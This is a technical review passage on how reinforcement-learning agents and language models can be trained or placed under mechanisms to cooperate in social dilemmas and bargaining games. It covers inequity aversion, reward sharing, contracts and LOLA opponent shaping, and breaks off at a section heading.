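# Training AI agents to cooperate in mixed-motive and bargaining games

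## Mixed-motive games and why ordinary training ends in defection

In a mixed-motive game, two or more players have interests that partly coincide and partly conflict. Examples include a buyer and seller haggling over a price, and fishing fleets sharing one stock. The players can all gain by cooperating, but each can often gain more by leaving the others to make the sacrifices that cooperation requires. Researchers in multi-agent learning study these games because artificial agents that each learn to increase their own reward often end up with less than they could have had together.

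Game theory sorts games by how the players' payoffs are related. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) separates common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward, from zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between the two. The review illustrates the difference with a football team. Players who care only about winning have a common payoff. If the club pays a bonus for each goal, a player may shoot when a pass would serve the team better, and the game among teammates becomes mixed-motive. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, the players face a social dilemma, in which each gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do.

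### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is the player's payoff and the second is the co-player's. A co-player is any other agent in the game.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
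| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that earns the most against a given choice by the co-player. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the best response in both cases. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each player's choice is a best response to the others', so that nobody gains by changing alone. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) points out that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of this game, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

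An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that isn't Pareto-optimal. One-sided defection is, because any change would leave the defector worse off, so Pareto optimality alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Collective welfare, the sum of all payoffs, distinguishes the outcomes more clearly. It is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for one-sided defection and 2 for mutual defection.

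Du and colleagues name two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish for 5 instead of 3, and fear is the wish to avoid 0 when the co-player defects. Either motive is enough to create a social dilemma, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

### Learning by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Its return is the sum of its rewards over a game, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff one round later is worth 2.43. One can also read γ as the probability that the game continues for another round.

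Many systems learn by policy gradient. The policy depends on adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The learning algorithm estimates from played games which small change in those numbers would raise the expected return fastest, makes that change, and repeats. In effect, actions that led to better returns than usual become more probable.

For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the policy needs only one number, the probability p of cooperating. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is

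3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and the slope of this expression with respect to p is −(1 + q). The slope is −2 against a certain cooperator and −1 against a certain defector, the same two numbers as before. It is negative for every q, so each step of learning makes the agent cooperate less. A co-player that learns by the same method lowers q for the same reason. The two can start near 3 points each and finish at 1, although every single step was an improvement for the agent that took it, given what the other was doing at that moment.

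Repeating the game does not change this calculation if the co-player's moves do not depend on the agent's. An untrained co-player usually meets this condition because it acts more or less at random, whatever happened in the previous round. Bertrand and colleagues show the same for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value in each situation. When both players choose at random, the only policy consistent with the resulting estimates is to always defect. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which independent policy-gradient learners converge to mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Language models also drift towards greedy play under ordinary training.

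### What repetition makes possible

The picture changes once a player can remember and respond. Suppose that the co-player follows the strategy known as grim trigger: it cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

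3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), that is, when γ ≥ 1/2.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the values on either side of the threshold. With a discount factor of γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. If the same learning algorithm defects at one setting and cooperates at the other, that may show only the effect of the discount factor, not a property of the algorithm.

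Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move, so it punishes a single defection for only one round. Permanent defection against it stops beating steady cooperation at the same threshold, γ = 1/2, but an agent can also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next while tit-for-tat defects. Alternating is worth 5/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.6 this is 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. Alternating stays ahead until γ reaches 2/3, so players must be more patient for this lighter punishment to sustain cooperation.

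The repeated game therefore has cooperative equilibria, along with many others. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each of them more than 1, the amount a player can secure by always defecting. Garrido-Merchán calculates that this includes an equilibrium in which one player averages 4.3 points a round and the other 1.01. We therefore learn little about how two agents behave from a report that they "reached an equilibrium" of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation also requires memory, because an agent that cannot condition its move on earlier rounds can sustain only mutual defection.

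It is hard to get from a random start to one of the good equilibria. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, call these equilibria "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximise their own reward. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain the obstacle exactly in a slightly simpler version of the game, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the co-player's by b. They define a co-player's reciprocity, r, as how much more likely it is to cooperate after a cooperative move than after a defection. One more act of cooperation loses the agent c and brings back b × r, so the gradient points towards cooperation if r is greater than c/b and towards defection if r is smaller. If b is twice c, for example, the gradient favours cooperation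 only when the co-player is more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. A population of random strategies has an average reciprocity of zero, so on average the gradient initially points towards defection.

Ordinary learning can still lead to cooperation, as a simulation in the same paper shows. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that all adjusted their strategies at once by following their own payoff gradients. When every agent learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely between agents, it approached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Forgiveness collapsed early in both populations, but the slow learners in the mixed population still had strongly reciprocal strategies at that point, so cooperating with them earned a higher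 payoff than defecting. Each agent's strategy consisted of only two numbers, and the agents could compute their gradients exactly, so the finding does not directly apply to neural networks that learn from noisy play.

Bertrand and colleagues prove another exception. Two copies of a Q-learner can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The learner has to start with optimistic estimates of what cooperation will earn, and the discount factor γ has to exceed the gain from defecting once divided by the loss from one round of mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain and the loss are both 2, so γ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The result holds for prisoner's dilemmas with a weaker temptation to defect. Ordinary training therefore usually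 ends in defection, but exceptions can occur depending on details such as starting values, learning rates and the exact payoffs.

### Why self-play is not enough

Self-play trains an agent against current or past copies of itself. It has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, and it still works in new games of the same type. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play and no reward except winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

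Such success has a theoretical basis in finite two-player zero-sum games. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) explains that a Nash equilibrium strategy in these games secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move with probability one third breaks even on average against everyone. An agent that learns such a strategy through self-play therefore has the same guarantee against opponents it never trained with.

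Self-play does not always find an equilibrium, even in zero-sum games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites a convergence proof for zero-sum games in which the players see everything. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a counter-example from the same class of games for the simplest form of self-play, where each new policy is a best response to the opponent's previous one. Both can be right because convergence depends on the algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest form cycles endlessly through rock, paper and scissors. Garrido-Merchán stresses that many of the classical guarantees apply to the average of all the policies produced along the way, not to the last one.

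In a mixed-motive game, agents that converge to an equilibrium may still do poorly, because equilibria can differ enormously in value and learning doesn't inherently favor the better ones. Garrido-Merchán analyzes noisy learners in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each in his version, or settle for a safer equilibrium worth 3. As the noise in their choices shrinks, the pair spends nearly all its time in the safer, poorer equilibrium. More training data would not help, because the learning process itself favors safety.

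The agents are also all learning at the same time, so each agent's environment changes whenever the others update their policies. Older experience therefore comes from games against policies the others no longer use. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, memoryless learning rule in which each player knows only its own payoffs can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. This result does not fully apply to rules with some memory and randomness, but no known rule reliably leads to a good equilibrium in every kind of game.

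Agents trained by self-play can also fail with unfamiliar partners, even when the players' interests don't conflict. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which two players each choose a or b and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Two self-play runs that differ only in their random seed may settle on different choices, one on a and the other on b. Agents from the same run play perfectly together, but an agent from the first run earns nothing with an agent from the second.

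### Bargaining

Some mixed-motive games are mainly about division. The players all want a deal, and each wants the deal that suits it best. The theory describes such a bargaining problem by the set of payoff combinations that an agreement could produce and by the disagreement point, which is what each player receives if the talks fail. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the players should choose the feasible outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂ and disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, the Nash bargaining solution maximises

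(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u₁ ≥ d₁ and u₂ ≥ d₂.

Suppose that two players divide ten coins, and that without a deal the first would have four coins from elsewhere and the second none. If the first takes x coins, the product of their gains over these fallbacks is (x − 4)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 7. The second player then receives three coins, and each gains three over its fallback. A better fallback leads to a larger share. In the prisoner's dilemma, with mutual defection as the disagreement point, the solution is mutual cooperation, where the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With more players, the product has one factor for each player.

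Nash derived the formula from four requirements. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, and players in identical positions must receive the same payoff. Changing the units of one player's payoffs must not alter the deal, and neither must removing options the players would not have chosen. The formula is the only rule that meets all four requirements, though other standards of fairness replace one of them and divide the gains differently.

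An actual negotiation need not end at this point. If the players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each rejection multiplies the pie's value by a factor δ below 1, the first proposer can claim a share of 1/(1 + δ). By Garrido-Merchán's figures, that share is two thirds when δ is 0.5 and 50.25 percent when δ is 0.99. Very patient players therefore come close to the equal split that Nash's formula recommends for this case, but when players are impatient, proposing first gives a large advantage, however well the other side has trained.

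The problem with conventions also arises in bargaining. If both players in the coin example name a share simultaneously, and receive what they name only if the two demands total ten or less, then every division that leaves the first player at least four coins is a Nash equilibrium. A first player that has learned to demand seven may meet a second player that has learned, with another partner, to demand five. Their demands total twelve, so the deal fails, and the first player gets four coins while the second gets none.

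### Three tests for trained cooperation

High scores among agents that trained together are therefore weak evidence that a method produces cooperation. Three tests ask for more.

One measure is collective welfare, or whether the players' summed payoffs exceed what selfish learners achieve. Du and colleagues warn that the sum can hide a very unequal division and suggest reading it alongside a measure of inequality or the payoff of the worst-off player. The sum also leaves out non-players affected by the game.

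Another test is robustness against exploitation, meaning that an agent stops cooperating when its co-player keeps taking advantage of it. Two agents that always cooperate achieve the highest possible collective welfare in the prisoner's dilemma, but against a constant defector either of them would earn 0 in every round while the defector earned 5. Tit-for-tat earns 0 against a constant defector only in the first round, then defects and limits the defector to 1 point per round. Pavlov does worse because it returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, which gives the defector 5 points every second round. A constant defector is impossible to exploit, so this test is informative only when combined with the test of collective welfare.

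The remaining test is whether an agent succeeds with unfamiliar partners. An agent's score with its training partners reflects the whole group, as Garrido-Merchán notes, and is weak evidence about the agent's own policy. Researchers can pair agents from separate training runs (cross-play) or test an agent with partners it has never met, including people. Du and colleagues ask that an agent cooperate with strangers who reciprocate while resisting those who try to exploit it. Strangers also make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, the two take turns retaliating from then on and average 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. After the same mistake, two grim-trigger players both end up defecting for the rest of the game, earning 1 point each per round.

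## Cleanup and Harvest: changing the rewards or the rules

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing one of two moves, but agents that share a fishery or an irrigation canal have to learn a whole course of action, so cooperation becomes a property of the policy. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) study games of this kind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They train some policies under conditions that favour cooperation and others under conditions that favour selfishness, let them play one another, and enter the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the conditions for an ordinary social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, more than cooperating with a defector, and more than taking turns at exploiting each other. The players must also have a reason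 to defect, either greed or fear.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while, but firing earns no direct reward. Each agent learned to maximize its own reward through deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network. The agents fired often when apples were scarce and less often when they were plentiful. Larger networks made them more aggressive, because aiming the beam is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. Larger networks made these agents more cooperative, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

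In both of these games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily, which is surprising because patience makes cooperation worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues suggest that the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed. Agents may therefore be peaceful simply because they haven't yet learned how to fight.

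### The two games

Much of the later work uses two other grid worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, whose rules Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set out in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five agents play for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the squares around it, and each apple is worth 1 point.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate river. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each game starts with waste just above that level. An agent gets no reward for cleaning and has to leave the field to do it. A clean river is a public good because everyone benefits from it, regardless of who cleaned it.

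In Harvest, the apples are a shared resource that the agents can destroy. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of regrowing its apple if at least three other apples are nearby, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and 0% if there are none. The average wait therefore rises from 20 steps to 200 as a patch thins out. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 point, but no apples grow there for the rest of the game. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

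The two games tempt agents to defect for different reasons. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how an agent's earnings from cooperating or defecting depend on the number of other agents cooperating, using *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of these and other games. In Cleanup, the motive to defect is greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, and once enough do, another agent earns more by harvesting than by joining them. In the open version of Harvest, the motive is fear. An agent does best by cooperating if everyone else does, but a single defector severely reduces what the others earn.

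Selfish learners fail in both games. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), the agents at first fine one another so often that their total score is negative. They soon learn to stop fining, but not to clean the river or spare the last apples. Selfish agents also did poorly in Guo and colleagues' recent experiments, scoring 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open Harvest, while agents rewarded for the group's total scored 970 and 420. Maps and rules vary between papers, so scores are comparable only within one paper.

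### Penalties for inequality

One remedy is to change what each agent learns from. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people in experiments give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. With N players, agent i receives the adjusted reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward from the game at this step and the sums run over all co-players j. The term with α penalises the agent for having less than others, and the term with β penalises it for having more. The paper compares them to envy and guilt.

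The quantities eᵢ and eⱼ are smoothed rewards. Each agent's smoothed reward is its current reward plus a fraction of its previous smoothed reward, so an apple counts fully when the agent eats it and less at each later step. Rewards are smoothed because two agents that eat equally often rarely eat at the same step, so comparing single steps would show inequality where there is none. Every agent can see all agents' smoothed rewards.

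The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose an agent has just earned a reward of 1 for eating an apple, which brings its smoothed reward to 4, and its four co-players have smoothed rewards of 8, 2, 2 and 0. It is 4 behind the leader, so the envy penalty is 5/4 × 4 = 5. It is ahead of the others by 2, 2 and 4, so the guilt penalty is 0.05/4 × 8 = 0.1. Its adjusted reward for eating the apple is therefore 1 − 5 − 0.1 = −4.1.

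An agent in the same position with only the envy penalty gets 1 − 5 = −4 for eating the apple. If it fines the leader instead, it loses 1 point and the leader's smoothed reward drops to −42. Nobody is ahead of it any more, so the penalty disappears and its adjusted reward is −1. Envy thus gives an agent a selfish reason to punish whoever takes the most. Guilt works directly on the agent that is ahead. The penalty of 0.1 is small compared with the reward for an apple, but it applies at every step for as long as the gap lasts.

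Guilty agents solved Cleanup, but envious agents did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. A guilty agent reduces its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. A fine makes harvesting less attractive but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest the result was the reverse. Guilt helped only a little, because an agent's lead over the others depends on which apples happen to be nearby and is a poor sign of whether it is harvesting sustainably. Envy helped much more, and a single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined the others just when they took too many. The group ate far more apples but lost a large part of the gain to fines.

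The penalty's benefit seems to depend on its timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared in both games. Without the penalty, a selfish learner has to connect an apple eaten now with an empty patch hundreds of steps later. The penalty gives it an immediate consequence to learn from instead.

### Sharing the rewards

A simpler change is to give every agent the sum of all rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, this sum rises with every player who cooperates, so cooperating becomes the best response to either move by the other player. Researchers have also used summed rewards to train negotiating agents and language models.

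In a larger game, this makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, because its reward rises whenever anybody eats an apple. It may also learn to do nothing while the others work. Hughes and colleagues add that the noise in the reward grows with the number of agents, that the others' rewards may be private, and that agents trained this way adapt too closely to the co-players they trained with.

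McKee and colleagues gave each agent a preferred balance between itself and the others, an idea from social psychology known as social value orientation. The balance is an angle, θ = arctan(co-players' average reward / own reward), and the agent maximises

uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |θ* − θ|,

where θ* is its target angle and w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° asks for equal shares, and 90° asks for everything to go to the others. In the earlier example the agent has 4 and its co-players average 3, so the angle is about 37°.

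They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each game. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average total score and an equality index, which is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent earns everything. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples.

| Population | HarvestPatch: score | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: score | Cleanup: equality |
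|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

A preference for equal shares achieves very little by itself. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a group in which every agent earns the same low reward meets the 45° target perfectly. Groups in which every agent is altruistic earn much more in total but divide it very unequally. Each agent prefers that the others get the apples, but the group earns reward only when someone eats them, so a few agents specialise in eating while the rest support them.

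McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because mixed populations had higher median scores in both games, but the evidence is less clear than this suggests. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, and there were no uniform populations at 75°. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where mixing raised the scores slightly, but populations still failed at Cleanup and equality in that game fell. Some of the advantage may come from agents keeping a little self-interest rather than from diversity.

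The results in *SocialJax* support this explanation for Cleanup. Guo and colleagues trained agents that pass on part of their rewards, so that each agent values a co-player's point at some fraction, or weight, of its own. An agent with a weight of 0 is selfish, and a weight of 1 is equivalent to summing the rewards.

| Weight on a co-player's reward | Cleanup: return | Open Harvest: return |
|---|---|---|
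| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

In Cleanup, a weight of 0.5 gave nearly twice the return of summed rewards. This gap is larger than the variation between training runs, but the runs vary too much to clearly separate 0.5 from 0.75. Agents with the best weight cleaned about as much waste as those with summed rewards (107 river squares compared with 110), so the higher return didn't come from extra cleaning. Presumably they harvested better because each agent could again see the results of its own actions. Harvest needs nearly full sharing, since any remaining self-interest tempts an agent to take the last apple.

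The benchmark also confirms the older finding about social value orientation. Agents with a 45° target scored 51 in Cleanup and 68 in open Harvest, while those with a 90° target scored 1,411 and 255. In Harvest, the 90° agents still did worse than agents with summed rewards, though they left more apples standing. They sometimes avoided picking apples so that others could have them, which is wasteful if the others do the same.

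### Rewarding influence

All these methods require agents to see one another's rewards. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by rewarding an agent for affecting what others do. At each step the agent estimates how a co-player would have responded to each of the other actions it could have taken. Its bonus is the distance between two probability distributions over the co-player's next action, one given what the agent actually did and one averaged over the alternatives. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two are identical. If a co-player with two possible moves goes left with probability 0.9 after the agent's actual move, but with probability 0.5 on average, the bonus is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

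This formula has no term for anyone's welfare, yet total scores rose in both games. The paper reports results above the previous best of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, both from Hughes and colleagues. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus learned to move only when it was going after an apple. The others could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their field of view, so they had a reason to watch it. In a later experiment, each agent learned a model of the others, which let it estimate its influence without access to their policies.

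An agent can influence others without cooperating, as a person does by blocking a doorway. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence in uncooperative ways and that the result may depend on the game and the size of the bonus. They also report results from the best settings they found for each method, which tends to overstate performance. *SocialJax* tests neither influence rewards nor inequality penalties, so its newer figures do not show how well those two methods hold up.

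### Can others exploit an agent that cares?

An agent that values its co-players' rewards may keep giving to those who return nothing. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma values its own payoff plus w times its co-player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates if w is at least 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is at least 1/4. At w = 1, the player cooperates with everyone, even a constant defector. At w = 1/2, it defects against cooperators but cooperates with defectors.

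The inequality penalties do better in this small game. For a player that feels guilt with strength β, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, so it prefers mutual cooperation if β is at least 0.4. It still defects against a defector, because both players then get 1 and neither is ahead. The player therefore does whatever it expects the other player to do. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so fear of the other player defecting can still prevent cooperation.

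This protection did not carry over to Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because cooperation required a whole group of them. A cleaner cannot reserve the new apples for other cleaners, so any agent that stays in the field benefits from the cleaning. The envious agents in Harvest can at least reduce the reward for defecting, but doing so destroys a good part of what the group earns. None of these experiments shows a changed reward that both produces high collective welfare and withstands a determined free-rider.

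### Payments and contracts

Another approach leaves the agents selfish and changes the game. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let agents reward one another. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a second network that decides how much reward to give others for their actions. The agent trains this second network by working out how a reward will change the recipient's learning, and how the recipient's new behaviour will then affect the agent's own score. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other harvested and rewarded it. The method needs a good prediction of how the recipient learns, which is harder to get when the recipient belongs to someone else.

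Formal contracts replace this prediction with a commitment. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haupt and colleagues let agents agree in advance to binding transfers of reward under stated conditions. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector must give the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 for mutual defection. So cooperation is the best response in both cases, even for a selfish player, and a constant defector can no longer exploit anyone.

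Haupt and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe the whole game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game (one where the players' strategies remain best responses at every point) maximises collective welfare. The theorem does not guarantee a fair division. If one player proposes the contract and adds a signing fee of 1.9 points, it ends up with 4.9 points and the other with 3 − 1.9 = 1.1. The other player still gains by accepting, because mutual defection would give it only 1.

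### Comparing the rules with the same agents

Researchers usually have to build a learning agent for one set of rules, so they cannot easily tell whether a result comes from the agent or the rules. Language models can read new rules and play by them, so *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could compare several mechanisms across the same six models and four games.

The games are the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both reach $2. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with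 and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. Together they made over 50,000 decisions.

Under repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a record of each new partner's behaviour. One version showed only the partner's own past games, and another also covered the players the partner had met in them. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegated. The last mechanism was a contract with payments that depended on the players' actions. The models themselves wrote and voted on the proposals for mediators and contracts.

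The table gives the average score on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earn more than average become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
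| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half its decisions in most of the games and scored −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. This is direct evidence that cooperative models can be exploited, and selection would remove such a model from the population. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection favoured cooperation.

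Theory alone would not have predicted these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediation can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium in all four games. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation can too, if the game is likely enough to continue. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all these rules, because their contract procedure lacks the stronger guarantee that Haupt and colleagues proved. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on how well they understand the rules. Reputation worked badly partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record.

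The average score can also be high when the division is unequal. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. The selection result also calls for caution because nobody trained the models against these rules. Selection only changed the mix of six existing systems from 2024 and 2025, reducing the share of those that played badly. Agents trained to find loopholes in a contract would be a harder test.

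### Has the designer assumed the answer?

It may seem unremarkable that agents serve the group when a designer rewards them for the group's good. Hughes and colleagues raise this objection to summed rewards, since they want to explain how altruism arises in individuals. The objection partly applies to their own method, because they searched for the penalty strengths that gave the best results. McKee and colleagues likewise chose the weight w by testing which value earned altruistic populations the most.

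The experiments partly answer this objection. In Cleanup, summed rewards produced about half of what partial sharing achieved, whereas they would have produced the best outcome in every game if the reward alone determined the outcome. Guilt and envy each failed in one of the two games. Agents with a cooperative goal still have to discover who should clean, when to stop harvesting and which of their actions made a difference. The objection is weaker against influence rewards, because they contain no preference for anyone else's gain.

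The objection is stronger when the agents have different owners. A company can give all its own warehouse robots whatever reward works best, but it cannot choose the reward for a competitor's robots, and the competitor may profit by keeping them selfish. Tewolde and colleagues raise the same concern about prompting or training language models to be kind, because both methods depend on every user or developer choosing to apply them.

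Even selfish agents can accept a contract, but somebody has to observe what they do, enforce the payments and stop them from leaving when a payment is due. In a simulation, the program does all this automatically. The agents must also be able to transfer something that both sides value, which is easy with points but harder when one side would lose something it cannot replace.

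## LOLA: taking the other player's learning into account

When nobody can enforce a contract, a selfish agent can still give its co-player a reason to cooperate by returning cooperation and punishing defection, as tit-for-tat does. A naive learner, which improves its own reward and treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment, rarely discovers such a strategy, because the benefit comes only after the co-player has learned from it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) therefore builds the co-player's next learning step into the agent's objective. This method, LOLA, started a line of research on opponent shaping, which means choosing actions or updates for their effect on how a co-player learns.

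### The extra term

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the two players' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the players' expected returns. A naive learner holds θ₂ fixed and climbs its own return:

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁ stands for the slopes with respect to θ₁ and δ is the step size. A LOLA agent supposes that the co-player is about to take such a step itself, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is the co-player's learning rate. The agent climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after that step. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

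V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.

The last part multiplies each expected change in the co-player's parameters by its effect on the agent's return, and adds up the results. The agent can influence this sum because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Taking slopes with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA rule:

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In the new term, ∇₂V₁ is what the agent would gain from each change in the co-player's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how the agent's policy changes the gradient that the co-player follows. Their product points towards policies that lead a selfish co-player to learn behaviour that benefits the agent. The full derivative has one more part, because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues drop it to keep the rule focused on the co-player's learning.

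### Why the term rewards reciprocity

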